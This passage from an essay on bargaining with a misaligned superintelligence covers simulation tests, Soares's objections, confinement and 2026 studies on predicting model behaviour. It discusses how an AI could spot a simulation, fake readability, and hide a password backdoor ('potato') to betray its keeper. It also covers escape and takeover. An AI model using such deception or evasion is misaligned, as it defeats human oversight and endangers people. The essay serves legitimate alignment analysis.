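If alignment fails and a young AI takes over the real Earth, it can't rule out that it is in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to pass the test too. Once it has made a binding commitment, it can take the rest of the universe. As it expands, it will grow more confident that its world is real, because few simulators would bother to make one so large, but by then it can no longer go back on the commitment.

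Ten planets is a made-up number, and Matolcsi roughly outlines how he would adjust it based on what the AI does. He would reduce it in proportion to how many people the AI killed while taking over, but would still give 2 planets to an AI that permanently left some humans alive and free. He might also give 2 to an AI that killed everyone and ran their uploads in a virtual world. He would add up to 10 planets for improvements to Earth that he approved of and its inhabitants didn't really mind.

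Soares argued that humans couldn't specify what they wanted precisely enough for an AI to deliver it. Matolcsi thinks this matters much less here, because he is asking for people to be left alone rather than for an ideal future. The AI would have to guess what the simulators will reward, which resembles guessing what its trainers would reward.

### One chance in eleven

Let q be the probability that the young AI gives to being in a simulation. If it is, passing the test earns it 10 planets. If it isn't, passing means giving up one planet, the Earth. An AI that values every planet equally does better by passing if

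10q > 1 − q

which simplifies to q > 1/11, or about 9%. More generally, if the simulators give k planets for each planet that a real AI would give up, q has to be more than 1/(1 + k).

| Planets earned for each planet given up | Chance of being in a simulation at which the AI breaks even |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 |
| 10 | 1 in 11 |
| 100 | 1 in 101 |
| 1 million | about 1 in a million |

In the comments, Matolcsi gives an example of how an AI might estimate q. Suppose that half of all civilisations solve alignment, and that each of these runs two simulations in which an AI takes over. Out of 100 civilisations, 50 lose control to a real AI and the other 50 run 100 simulations. A young AI that knows only this should think it has a 2/3 chance of being in a simulation. If passing the test gains it ten planets when it is in a simulation and means giving up one when it is not, it gains an average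 of 10 × 2/3 − 1/3, or about 6.3 planets, by passing.

Sparing humans may mean giving up more than one planet, because the quickest way to expand might be to turn the Earth into a factory for space probes, which would kill everyone on it. Matolcsi cites an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that about three galaxies pass permanently out of reach each year, or one part in 5 billion of the reachable universe. Allowing for aliens who might be expanding towards us, Matolcsi puts the loss from a year's delay at no more than one part in a hundred million. To keep the same ten-to-one ratio, the simulators would have to hand over one part in ten million. If everyone now alive received an equal share of the universe, about 800 people could provide this by giving up their shares.

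The offer protects people much less during the takeover. If the AI's world is real, even a tiny improvement in its chance of winning is worth more to it than ten planets. Matolcsi doubts it would bomb Papua New Guinea for no reason, but he thinks it might well use weapons of mass destruction on the United States if that made the takeover more likely to succeed.

### An aligned successor makes the prediction

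Unlike Soares's keeper, Matolcsi's simulators run the AI and see what it does before deciding whether to reward it. Within a simulation, the reward therefore depends fully on the AI's choice.

The reward is also an ordinary effect of that choice, so a CDT agent that thinks it may be in a simulation has a reason to pass, although it would have no reason to pay the driver after reaching the city. Matolcsi sees this as an advantage because he thinks the first AI to take over might well follow something like CDT. He regards his proposal as equivalent to acausal trade between worlds where humans win and worlds where AIs win, but finds simulations easier to reason about.

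People alive today can contribute only by making it more likely that their successors will run the simulations. Matolcsi wrote his post largely so that an AI might read it and learn that some humans sincerely intend to run them. Dai replied that nobody can bind their successors, and compared the promise to a child's vow to spend their adult fortune on comic books. Matolcsi thought an adult would probably keep such a vow if it took only one part in a hundred million of the fortune. But Dai expects future people to have far better uses for their last planet than people now have for their last dollar, so even that fraction could seem like a lot.

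A young AI wouldn't know whether the successors would keep the promise either. One commenter suggested that the AI would put the chance at 50% and still accept the deal. If only half of successful civilisations run the simulations, those that do can make up for the others by doubling what they give the AI.

Matolcsi also thinks his own decision to pay is evidence that luckier versions of humanity will decide the same way, so people here would deserve part of the credit for their own rescue. Soares compared this to a child who watches a fireman carry a woman out of a burning building and says they would do the same if they were big and strong. The child may reason a little like the fireman, but contributes almost nothing to the rescue.

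### The young AI has to bind what it becomes

The proposal also changes which AI the predictor has to understand. In the release form, humans have to predict what a mature superintelligence will decide. In this proposal, only the young AI decides, and the mature one is supposed to have no choice.

To arrange this, the young AI has to solve its own alignment problem by building successors that will still keep its commitment after they become vastly more intelligent than it is. Matolcsi acknowledges that this could be difficult but says the AI can take as long as it needs. He points out that the AI would want to solve the problem anyway, because otherwise its successors might not want paperclips.

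The rules make the commitment harder to get right, because the AI can't become much smarter until it has finished. If it works slowly, it also loses more of the universe to delay. Its work is checked only in the simulations, where an AI that botches the commitment loses its reward. That gives a real AI a good reason to try hard, but nobody would be there to point out an honest mistake, and its successors could kill everyone a thousand years later.

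An AI would do even better by delaying its decision until it knew whether its world was real, so Matolcsi bans testing for this. He would fail an AI that built successors clever enough to detect the simulation, or one that began colonising space on a large scale, since the simulators would then have to simulate a much larger world. The ban works on a real AI only because it doesn't yet know that its world is real.

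### Simulated worlds that present humans could build

In 2022, Soares criticised a similar idea, in which present-day humans would train an AI in a series of increasingly complex simulated worlds. The idea is that the AI could never be sure it had reached the real one, so it would always have a reason to please them. Soares expects the AI to recognise reality when it gets there. The real world has vastly more computing power than any simulation humans could run, and it is the first world that convincingly explains how the AI came to exist. The AI could also make clever trades on the stock market and see whether prices reacted as they would with millions of real people trading. Or it could ask for the factors of a very large number, which are easy to check but very hard to find without a powerful computer.

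Current models are far weaker than the AI Soares has in mind, and they already sometimes remark that they are being tested.

Matolcsi agrees that humans couldn't fool a superintelligence with today's technology. The simulators he imagines would have the resources of many galaxies, and they could interfere with the AI's senses and even its thoughts. The AI couldn't know how much computing power exists outside its world, or whether the same physics applies there. If computer simulations weren't good enough, the simulators could let life evolve on real planets under a sky of fake stars, and watch until somebody built an AI.

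Soares also considered a plan in which the AI gives humans half the universe and the humans use some of it to simulate and reward copies of the AI. Suppose the reward is 1% of the universe. The AI would end up with 51% if it accepted the deal and 100% if it kept everything, so it would refuse. Matolcsi accepts this calculation, but in his proposal the rewards come from worlds where humans won, so the AI gains resources it could never have taken for itself.

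### An AI that doesn't count its copies

Soares raised a different objection in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. A paperclipper wants paperclips to exist and doesn't care how many copies of itself are in simulations. It would compare the total number of paperclips if every copy passed the test with the total if every copy refused. Adding copies doesn't add paperclips unless somebody spends resources making them.

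A toy calculation, which extends Matolcsi's numbers, shows how much this changes. Let w be the fraction of civilisations that solve alignment, n the number of simulations that each of them runs, and k the number of planets it gives to each AI that passes. A real AI gives up one planet by passing. If all the AIs want the same thing, passing gets them more of it in total when

w × n × k > 1 − w

The value of the simulations to a paperclipper depends only on their number multiplied by the reward in each. A million simulations that offer 10 planets each are worth as much to it as one that offers 10 million planets.

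An AI that does count its copies gets the same answer. Its chance of being in a simulation is wn/(wn + 1 − w), and substituting this for q in the earlier rule, q > 1/(1 + k), gives the same inequality. So Soares is right that the number of simulations makes no difference by itself, but this doesn't undermine Matolcsi's arithmetic. Matolcsi accepts the point for ideal agents but would still run a great many simulations, in case the AI is more like a person who ignores a tiny chance of an enormous prize.

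The same reasoning helps to answer a commenter's point, made by Lucius Bushnaq, that the AI could run simulations too. Suppose that humans win 1% of the time and run 1,000 simulations whenever they do. An AI that wins the other 99% of the time could also run about 1,000, and its younger self would then be 99% sure that it was not in a human simulation. Matolcsi replied that simulations take few resources to run and that the younger AI's choice depends on who rewards it. If the AI's simulations offer nothing for harming humans, they give its younger self no reason to do so, however many there are. The AI would have to offer a larger reward than the humans do, and a paperclipper wouldn't give up several planets to gain one.

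Soares objects that other simulators could also offer the AI rewards, and that they might want it to pursue its own goals well or fill the universe with tiny corkscrews rather than be kind to humans. Matolcsi thinks a young AI on Earth would first suspect that Earth's own descendants were simulating it. He also argues that someone who wanted corkscrews would have little reason to care about this one planet, so humans should easily outbid them for it. He admits that the AI might think of so many possible simulators that it would ignore them all.

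Copies do matter to an AI that cares only about its own experiences. Soares thinks the proposal is a threat to such an AI, because its life would go better if nobody had made the offer, and nobody would make it if they knew the AI would refuse. An LDT agent ignores threats to avoid attracting more. Matolcsi replies that he wants every simulated AI to end up glad it exists, including those that refuse, which is why he offers them a server.

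Matolcsi offers worse terms to an AI that wants only to survive. It would certainly survive if it handed power to an aligned successor, but would have a 50% chance if it only spared humans and at most a 25% chance if it did neither. Greenblatt objected that anyone could make demands of such an AI this way, so humans would be competing with every other civilisation that thought of it. Matolcsi came to agree that this part of the proposal would probably fail.

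### How often humans have to succeed

If few civilisations solve alignment, those that do must give more to compensate. The table uses the inequality above. The last column assumes that sparing humans delays the AI by a year, which loses it one hundred-millionth of the universe.

| Civilisations that solve alignment | Planets each must pay for every planet given up | Share of the universe each must pay for a year's delay |
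|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 in 11 | 10 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 999 | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 1 in a million | about a million | about 1% |
| 1 in 100 million | about 100 million | all of it |
| 1 in 10 billion | about 10 billion | about 100 universes |

Soares thinks the fraction could be far smaller than any of these. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, on which the world keeps splitting into branches where chance events turn out differently. The difficulty of alignment is the same in every branch. If it is much too hard for us, humans will fail in nearly all the branches that start from today, even if someone who doesn't know how hard it is would give us a 50% chance. Soares calculates that if humans would need about 75 lucky coin tosses to succeed, those in the surviving branches could barely buy the humans in the other branches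 a single star with everything they own.

Matolcsi doesn't see why the branches should start from today. The simulators could come from a branch that split off 200 years ago, or from any civilisation similar enough that somebody there would think of the same plan. Soares agrees that branches that separated 50 years ago probably include some that succeed, because chance events would have led to different people being born. But he thinks more distantly related simulators would care less about us in particular and have many more lost civilisations to rescue.

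Greenblatt argued that even recent branches must have better odds of success than 75 coin tosses all landing the right way. Suppose that Soares's work reduces the risk of an AI takeover by just one part in 10 billion. His birth depended on a little quantum luck, so similar luck could produce another person as useful as he is. Success by that route would be vastly more likely than getting 75 coin tosses right. Matolcsi added that if Soares really thought the odds were that long, he would save more lives by buying malaria bed nets. Soares replied that his work matters in the worlds where the outcome is still open, and that his figure applied to people already watching the AI's factories close in. His best guess was still that a doomed Earth would need more than 75 lucky tosses from now, though he hadn't thought about it in detail.

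Greenblatt's figure of one in 10 billion rules out 75 tosses, but as the last row of the table shows, it is not enough to save people if sparing them delays the AI by a year. At those odds, successful humans could compensate the AI for leaving the others one planet, but only if the AI gave up nothing else by sparing it.

### Whether the simulated AI has to match the real one

The calculations so far depend on the simulators knowing what kind of AI to simulate. But they have never met the AI that took over somebody else's Earth, and they might have N bits of uncertainty about it, which means 2^N equally plausible candidates. If N is 100, there are about 10^30 candidates. Giving 10 planets to each would take about ten million planets for every star system in the reachable universe.

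Matolcsi replied that no civilisation has to simulate all the candidate AIs, because each civilisation can pick some at random. A kind of AI that makes up one in 10^30 of the real AIs will then also make up about one in 10^30 of the simulated ones, so the ratio of simulated to real is the same for every kind. This method predicts the behaviour of a class of AIs, but its members can't exploit that as easily as they could exploit a human keeper, because a simulated AI that breaks the deal loses its own reward.

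Soares doubted that the simulators could pick from the right set. He compared the problem to a box of gas that was squeezed into one corner long ago and then spread out. One can easily invent a plausible current arrangement of the molecules, but almost none of these arrangements would return to the corner if one ran the laws of physics backwards. Starting with a plausible arrangement from ten minutes ago barely helps. To get an arrangement that could really have occurred, one has to start more or less from the beginning.

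By the same reasoning, a civilisation that the simulators invented might look realistic but have a history that physics would almost never produce. To avoid this, the simulators might have to simulate everything since the Big Bang. Soares guessed that simulators with plenty of resources would still have 50 bits of uncertainty, and possibly 1,000. Fifty bits means about 10^15 candidates. If only one civilisation in a billion survived to provide for them all, it would have to divide its resources 10^24 ways, which leaves about one star system for each.

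Matolcsi thought this misunderstood what the simulation was for. He imagined a universe with only two AIs. One wants paperclips and the other wants corkscrews, and they have different code and different histories. God tells them that one of them is in a simulation run by aliens and will receive 10 real planets if it gives up a simulated one. The other is in the real world and will lose any planet it gives up. Neither can tell which it is. If an AI gives up a planet, it has a 50% chance of gaining 10 planets and a 50% chance of losing one, so both give up a planet. The aliens have influenced the real AI without simulating anything like it.

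Soares objected that this story depends crucially on God telling the AIs that they are the only two and that both possibilities carry equal weight. An actual AI would have to judge for itself how likely a world like its own was to be real. He argued that a particular world is less likely to be simulated than to be real by a factor of 2^N, because the simulators could have chosen any of 2^N others.

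Matolcsi answered using the example in which the AI has a 2/3 chance of being in a simulation. The AI also knows the name of the head of the company that built it, that gravity on its planet is 9.8 metres per second squared, and that its makers have two eyes. Some of these details might almost never occur in a real universe, but the AI doesn't know which. Each detail is therefore equally surprising whether the world is real or simulated. The factor of 2^N applies to both possibilities and cancels out, so the probability stays at 2/3.

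### The length of the shortest description

A commenter objected that the two possibilities aren't equally simple. The commenter imagined the AI using Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of reasoning that considers every computer program that could produce the AI's observations and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. A program for a real Earth has to generate the universe's branches and pick out the right one. A program for a simulated Earth has to do this and then find the simulation inside that branch, so it is longer and gets less weight.

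Matolcsi replied that after picking a branch, the first program still has to find the Earth and the AI on it. The second has to find a planet with a server and then the AI inside the simulation, which he thought should take about as many bits. If the server made a difference, the simulators could instead use a real planet with evolved life, and the AI there would have no reason to think its own planet was easier to describe than any other.

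Soares agreed that this would work if the simulators had only one possible simulation to run. But they could run any of 2^N, so the program needs N more bits to specify which one they chose. Using a real planet would remove most of those bits if the simulators found one where intelligent life had evolved by itself. It wouldn't remove them if the simulators had to set the planet up partway through its history, for the same reason that starting the gas from ten minutes ago doesn't help.

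This last possibility helped change Soares's mind. Matolcsi had offered to bet $100 on the dispute, with judges to decide it, and he persuaded Soares on two points while they were settling the terms. First, simulators who are very uncertain on paper can still avoid the problem with the gas, for example by waiting for a nearby species to evolve and build an AI, and using that AI as their sample. Second, even when simulators guess badly, AIs as a group end up with more resources if they accept convincing offers. Soares added the condition that an AI must not be able to predict any difference between the goals of real and simulated AIs. He withdrew his claim that the simulators' uncertainty defeats the trade.

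The commenter who had raised the point about program length objected that most of the worlds simulators might invent would differ in some way from any real one, and that an ideal reasoner could detect this. If it found no such difference in its own world, it would have good evidence that its world was real. The commenter conceded that this argument requires telling a very good simulation from a perfect one, which no limited mind can do. Soares then partly returned to his earlier view. He agreed that simulators would probably find it hard to fool a superintelligence, and said that they would have far less to offer if they couldn't fool it.

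### How much the young AI would have to notice

Soares's argument holds if the AI can notice all N bits of difference between invented worlds and real ones, since it would then be practically certain that its world was real. Matolcsi's claim that the factor of 2^N cancels exactly holds if the AI can notice none of those bits.

A little evidence that it is in the real world could be enough to make the AI refuse the deal. In Matolcsi's example, the odds are 2 to 1 that the AI is in a simulation. With a reward of ten planets, it does better by refusing once those odds fall below 1 to 10. That takes evidence 20 times more likely in a real world than in a simulated one, or slightly more than four bits. Each time the simulators double the reward, the AI needs one more bit of evidence before refusing is the better choice.

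| Reward for giving up one planet | Coin tosses' worth of evidence the deal survives |
|---|---|
| 10 planets | 4 |
| 1,000 planets | 11 |
| 1 million planets | 21 |
| 1 trillion planets | 41 |

The AI could gather this evidence by thinking about what it already knew, without breaking the ban on testing. Matolcsi mentions, for example, that the simulators would refuse on ethical grounds to create a permanently miserable AI, so an AI in that condition could conclude that it was in the real world and was free to kill everyone. He says the simulators also can't limit themselves to AIs without feelings, because an AI that had feelings would then know it was real.

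The AI's goal might also be evidence about whether it is in a simulation. Suppose that paperclippers make up 2% of real young AIs, but the simulators misjudge this and make them only 1% of simulated ones. A paperclipper that knew this would halve its estimate of the odds that it was in a simulation. It would then accept ten planets only if simulations made up more than one in six of all young AIs' worlds, instead of one in eleven. If the simulators never thought to simulate paperclippers, a paperclipper that knew this would refuse.

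Matolcsi sees no reason why a young AI should know better than a civilisation of superintelligences what real worlds are like. That seems right about its general knowledge, but the simulators have to get every noticeable detail right, because the AI needs to find only a few mistakes. They can, however, inspect its thoughts, discard any simulation in which it becomes suspicious for good reason, and try again. Neither Matolcsi nor Soares has estimated how many bits of difference between the simulation and a real world would remain after that. Soares's later remarks are about a superintelligence, while the proposal needs to fool only a young AI, and only until it has bound itself.

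Soares now thinks the realistic version of the deal doesn't need simulations. In that version, an AI keeps scans of its makers' brains to sell to whoever it meets in space, which could include successful humans offering a star. Many of the other buyers might want the scans for strange purposes. Matolcsi would also run invented simulations, because otherwise an AI that found no friendly aliens within reach would have no reason to keep anyone alive.

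## Whether the AI could make itself readable to weaker predictors

An AI that really would give humans or their successors a share is more likely to be let out if they can tell that it would, so it has a reason to help them predict its decision. It could rearrange its mind so that the part that makes this decision is short and easy to understand, explain what the other parts do, or write a proof for its keeper to check. With this help, people might be able to work out a superintelligence's decision even if they could never do so by themselves.

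Soares grants that if some humans really would release only an AI they could read, a paperclipper under their control would have a reason to become readable to them. But he argues that it would have a stronger reason to seem readable while planning to betray them, since that would also get it released and let it keep everything.

### Arguments that a traitor could also make

A keeper learns something from an AI's argument only if a traitor would have been less likely to make it than an honest AI. Suppose the keeper thinks the AI is as likely to pay as to betray. An honest AI would certainly offer an explanation of its code, and a traitor could offer an equally convincing one 90% of the time. Hearing the explanation should raise the keeper's estimate that the AI will pay from 50% to about 53%. If a traitor could always match the explanation, the estimate should stay at 50%, however persuasive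 it sounds. Soares thinks a traitor could match any explanation when the AI is a mass of numbers with parts nobody understands.

Listening to the AI is also risky, because each argument gives it another chance to mislead the keeper or exploit weaknesses in human psychology. The keeper has to understand the AI well enough to see, without taking its word for it, that it has no way of faking.

Whether faking is the better plan depends on how often it works. Suppose the keeper always releases an AI that is readable and would hand over the share asked for. By the earlier limit on the share, an AI asked for half the universe does better by faking if fakes work more than half the time, while an AI asked for a millionth does better by faking only if they work more than 999,999 times in a million. So a keeper who asks for very little makes honesty the better plan unless the AI is almost certain to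 get away with faking. Soares expects a superintelligence to be about that certain of getting away with it.

Becoming readable may also make the AI less capable. If so, it loses some fraction k of what it could otherwise achieve, and honesty leaves it with only about 1 − s − k, where s is the share it gives up. When s is a trillionth of the universe, k could easily be larger. The AI could keep k small by making only one small part of itself readable, the part that holds the commitment. The keeper would then have to confirm that no other part could later overwrite the commitment, which means understanding the rest as well.

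### The password

An AI might also be readable to some observers and not to others. In Soares's example, the hidden password that tests a keeper's understanding also sorts the AI's trading partners:

1. The AI leaves most of its mind fairly clear and adds a few extra parts in a corner that humans can't follow.
2. The extra parts make it keep bargains only with those who have found the password, "potato".
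3. The human keeper reads the clear parts, sees something that looks like LDT, puts the rest down to ordinary complexity, and releases the AI.
4. An alien superintelligence reads all of it and repeats the password, and the two cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.
5. The AI betrays the keeper.

The AI in this example is still following LDT. It pays those whose choice depends on its own, and it uses the password to identify them. It gives up nothing in its dealings with other superintelligences, so it hasn't ruined its reputation to cheat humans.

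The trick works only if the AI's keeper tolerates parts of its mind they can't follow. A keeper who refused to release any AI with such parts would give the AI a reason to remove them. Soares says he would refuse, but this means rejecting every AI whose mind is mostly unreadable to him, including honest ones, while competitors continue with theirs.

Soares also considers whether the password would put off the AI's other trading partners. Some might object on principle to how the AI treated humans, though he doubts this would matter much. Others might be just clever enough to follow the AI's decisions without the extra parts but not with them, and the AI would lose their trade. He isn't sure how much obscurity an AI would choose, because each extra part lets it exploit more weak minds but drives away more partners that have trouble following it. He guesses that the AI gains more by exploiting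 weak minds. If many evolved species release AIs on a guess, it could gain a great deal from them, and he would be shocked if an alien superintelligence that could use whole star systems for computation had trouble with a few extra parts.

That guess is much safer when the payment is half the universe than when it is small. An AI that adds a password to avoid paying a trillionth gains only that trillionth, so losing even a little trade could make the password a mistake. But the AI could delete the extra parts after its release, before it met anybody. It would then lose trade only if potential partners found out what it had done and cared about that rather than how it was built. One reader of Soares's argument similarly said that an LDT agent has a reason to be good to cooperate-rocks only if others can learn how it treats them.

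### Whether checking a bargain is as hard as alignment

Soares's other reply is that "Those who can deal with devils, don't need to". To check a bargain, the keeper has to read in the AI's code that it will give humans what they want because of the bargain. Giving humans what they want unconditionally is a simpler property, so Soares argues that someone who can recognise the conditional property could also recognise the unconditional one, and could therefore get an aligned AI without the bargain. But he says it isn't clear to him whether people could understand an alien mind well enough to bargain with it and still be unable to build an aligned one, though he would mostly bet against it. He also thinks it would be a bad idea to build a misaligned superintelligence to find out.

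Being able to recognise an aligned AI doesn't mean being able to build one. A commenter who had independently arrived at Soares's objection added that, for someone who couldn't be tricked, checking code might be easier than writing it from scratch. Many problems, such as factorising large numbers, have solutions that are easier to check than to find. If aligned designs are rare, a person who could recognise one might still need centuries to find it.

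Soares can answer that the confined superintelligence could do the searching, since he proposes keeping it on disk until it writes the code of an aligned successor that would give it 0.1% of the universe. But that is also a bargain, with the humans now giving up a share of the universe. So if checking is easier than building, humans who can check still need something from the AI, and the remaining dispute is over how much it gets in return.

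Checking a program can also be harder than building one, if somebody else built it. Any programmer can write a program that is certain to stop, but for some programs nobody can tell in practice whether they will. Leaving backdoors out of your own code is trivial, but ruling them out in a file from the internet is hard, and having the source code helps only somewhat. In an older discussion of a confined paperclipper, a commenter expected it to be easier to make an AI friendly than to verify that one was, because people can write code with verification in mind, while a hostile AI would make its code hard to verify. If that is right, dealing with devils takes more skill than summoning angels, and Soares's slogan understates his case.

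A way around this is to make the AI supply a program together with a proof that the program has the property humans want. A short automatic checker would then check the proof. Nobody would have to examine an arbitrary program, read the AI's prose, or pass that prose around dozens of reviewers, each of whom the AI might manipulate. In the same discussion, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that any theory of how to make AI friendly should supply a proof system of this kind for some restricted class of programs.

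A proof also meets Soares's demand for an argument that a traitor couldn't make, because a sound system can't prove a false statement. The hard part is stating formally what it means for this AI, and everything it later builds, to give humans a share of something they value. If the statement has a loophole, a traitor could give a valid proof of it. Writing a statement without loopholes is a large part of alignment, so Soares seems to be mostly right on this point.

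Another commenter pointed out that people who read source code written by other people are safe from direct manipulation, even if the program would be superintelligent when run, because the AI doesn't exist yet and can't have planted anything. This would remove one of Soares's two main worries, but only for an AI whose decision procedure is in the source code. For a trained model, people mostly write the training program, and the decision procedure is in the numbers that training produces. A third commenter wanted developers to be able to point to where an AI models human values, where it represents its own, and how the first influences the second. Developers who could do that would already have much of what alignment requires.

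### Small bargains between a readable AI and humans it can't manipulate

The most detailed reply to Soares came from a commenter who listed obstacles before reading his list. The commenter assumed perfect confinement, humans immune to manipulation, and an AI that the humans could fully understand if it tried to be readable. Under those assumptions, the remaining obstacles reduced the payment but didn't eliminate it.

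Humans could tell the AI to translate what they want into its own terms and to teach them enough theory to judge the result. In return, they would promise not to use the lessons to build an aligned AI of their own. This answers the claim that humans who could check a bargain wouldn't need one. By the end of the lessons, they might well be able to build an aligned AI without the bargain, but they would have promised not to in order to get the lessons. The AI would be relying on that promise, but it is in a far better position to predict humans than they are to predict it.

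The AI would give humans little because it could make a deal with a rival laboratory's AI instead. If the rival is six months behind, its AI will control almost everything that the first one could have controlled, so the humans are offering only a six-month head start. The commenter guessed that this might be worth one to ten galaxies for the next trillion years, if there are few aliens. Toby Ord's estimate that three galaxies pass out of reach each year gives a similar answer of one or two galaxies. If all of humanity acted together and no rival existed, the AI could still offer to stay confined and leave this region of space to aliens who would give it something in return. Humans could then ask for at most what the aliens couldn't match, which is the use of each region from the time the AI could first reach it until the aliens could.

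The commenter called the assumptions massive. The third, that an AI can make itself readable if it tries, is the point in dispute, so the reply supports a conditional claim that Soares more or less accepts. The reply still suggests that he overstates how much else would go wrong.

### Making the AI report what it believes

Readability might not have to depend on the AI's goodwill. In replying to Soares, Noosphere89 relies on methods from research on eliciting latent knowledge, which aims to get honest reports from an AI even when humans can't check the answers. The post assumes either a general solution to this problem or one that works only for the questions relevant here.

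If this worked, a keeper could ask whether the AI planned to betray them, and the answer would reflect the beliefs and plans behind its decisions rather than what it wanted the keeper to hear. An AI that planned betrayal would then answer differently from an honest one, so the keeper's choice could really depend on the AI, though only on what it currently intends. A reader of Soares's argument had supposed that with good enough mind-reading one could ask the AI whether it was lying, but conceded after going through the steps that even this might be quite complicated.

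Noosphere89 spends more of the post on a different argument, which is that the universe is probably infinite and so contains infinitely many humans and infinitely many misaligned AIs. If each side trades as a bloc, the two are equally matched, and humans should get half. A commenter called interstice objected that dividing an infinite universe requires weighting the copies, because counting them doesn't work, and that the weights could give one side far more bargaining power than the other. Noosphere89 replied that the weighting interstice suggested also has serious problems.

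That doesn't justify the tie, because if paperclippers and staple-makers count as two blocs, each is also infinite, and the same reasoning gives humans a third. Dividing the AIs into more blocs can make the human share as small as anyone likes. Even a fair way of splitting the universe would leave open whether any human's choice depended on what an AI was going to do, and Soares denies that any does.

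In the comments, Jacob Cannell defended the idea of stopping an AI from putting on an act by raising it in a simulated world where computers don't exist and can't be invented. Its design might be superhuman if given a modern education, but the AI would lack the concepts it needed to suspect that someone was running its world. Another commenter thought a capable AI might suspect this anyway, as some humans do. Cannell's method is meant to evaluate designs, not individual AIs, so at best humans would learn about a class of AIs. An AI that has never heard of humans also hasn't decided whether to pay them, so they would have no decision to read yet.

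### How well observers predict the models that exist

Researchers have begun to measure whether a model's internals or explanations help an observer predict what it will do. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three tools that translate a model's internal activity into words or labelled features. They first had an AI agent look for odd behaviour in Google's Gemma-3-27B and edit the prompts to find the cause. In one case, the model misstated the range of a small random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

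A much stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then read the original exchange and a proposed edit and estimated how likely the edit was to change the behaviour substantially. Its score was the chance that it rated a random edit that mattered above a random one that didn't. Across 1,294 predictions, giving it the tools changed this score by between −0.012 and +0.004, depending on the tool and settings, and none of the changes was distinguishable from zero. The tools usually picked up both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever the connection between them. One tool's output included an explicit statement of the cause for only 0.6% of the edits that mattered. The keeper would be in a worse position, because the observer in this test was more capable than the model it was reading.

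The same kinds of tools have done well at finding secrets that researchers trained into a model. In one test, a model had to keep a word secret, and an observer could recover it by looking for concepts that were active inside the model but absent from the conversation. This is encouraging because the task is similar to finding "potato". But Karvonen and colleagues attribute these successes to the narrow training that implants a secret, which leaves a conspicuous anomaly in the model. An AI that hid its own password would presumably choose a hiding place to evade the keeper's tools.

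A model's internals can be more informative about what it is already doing. *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering* (2026) applied a simple linear formula to a model's internal activity partway through its reasoning to predict how likely it was to end up behaving in a certain way. In every setting, the formula did much better than guessing the average. A keeper could use something similar on an AI that was already deciding whether to honor the bargain, but that decision lies in the distant future.

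Stated reasoning has a better record. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) asked 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, along with their reasons. Five other models, mostly smaller than the leading ones, then predicted each model's answer to a similar case that differed in at most two details, both with and without the explanation. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, the explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) ran a similar before-and-after test on human users as well as AI judges, and Mayne and colleagues describe Hong and Roth's results as positive.

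Depending on the model, 5% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it swerved. Explanations helped least on moral dilemmas, with 6% of the possible improvement, compared with 43% for diabetes diagnosis. Deciding whether to honour a debt to humans is probably more like a moral dilemma than a diagnosis.

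These error rates should not be used in the earlier formula, because a 7% rate of misleading explanations does not mean that 7% of traitors would get through. The models had no evident reason to mislead anyone, and Mayne and colleagues say it is an open problem how reliable explanations are when a model does have one. They also warn that an average may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case, and a superintelligence with a universe to gain would be close to the worst case.

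The two studies reached different results on whether a model can provide information about itself that outsiders can't. Mayne and colleagues found that a model's own explanation closed 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points more of the gap to perfect prediction than an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict both themselves and each other, and found that each predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. The studies used different tasks and models, so both results may be right. If the second result held for more capable AIs, the keeper would learn little from an AI's help that an outsider with enough data couldn't learn.

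All these predictions are about what the same model will do with a slightly different prompt or a little later in the same answer. The keeper needs to predict a different system, one that the confined AI or its successors will design, in a situation that will arise only once. The researchers could also check every prediction by running the model. Karvonen and colleagues say this makes their test easier than the cases where people most need such tools, and they regard failure on it as a bad sign for those cases.
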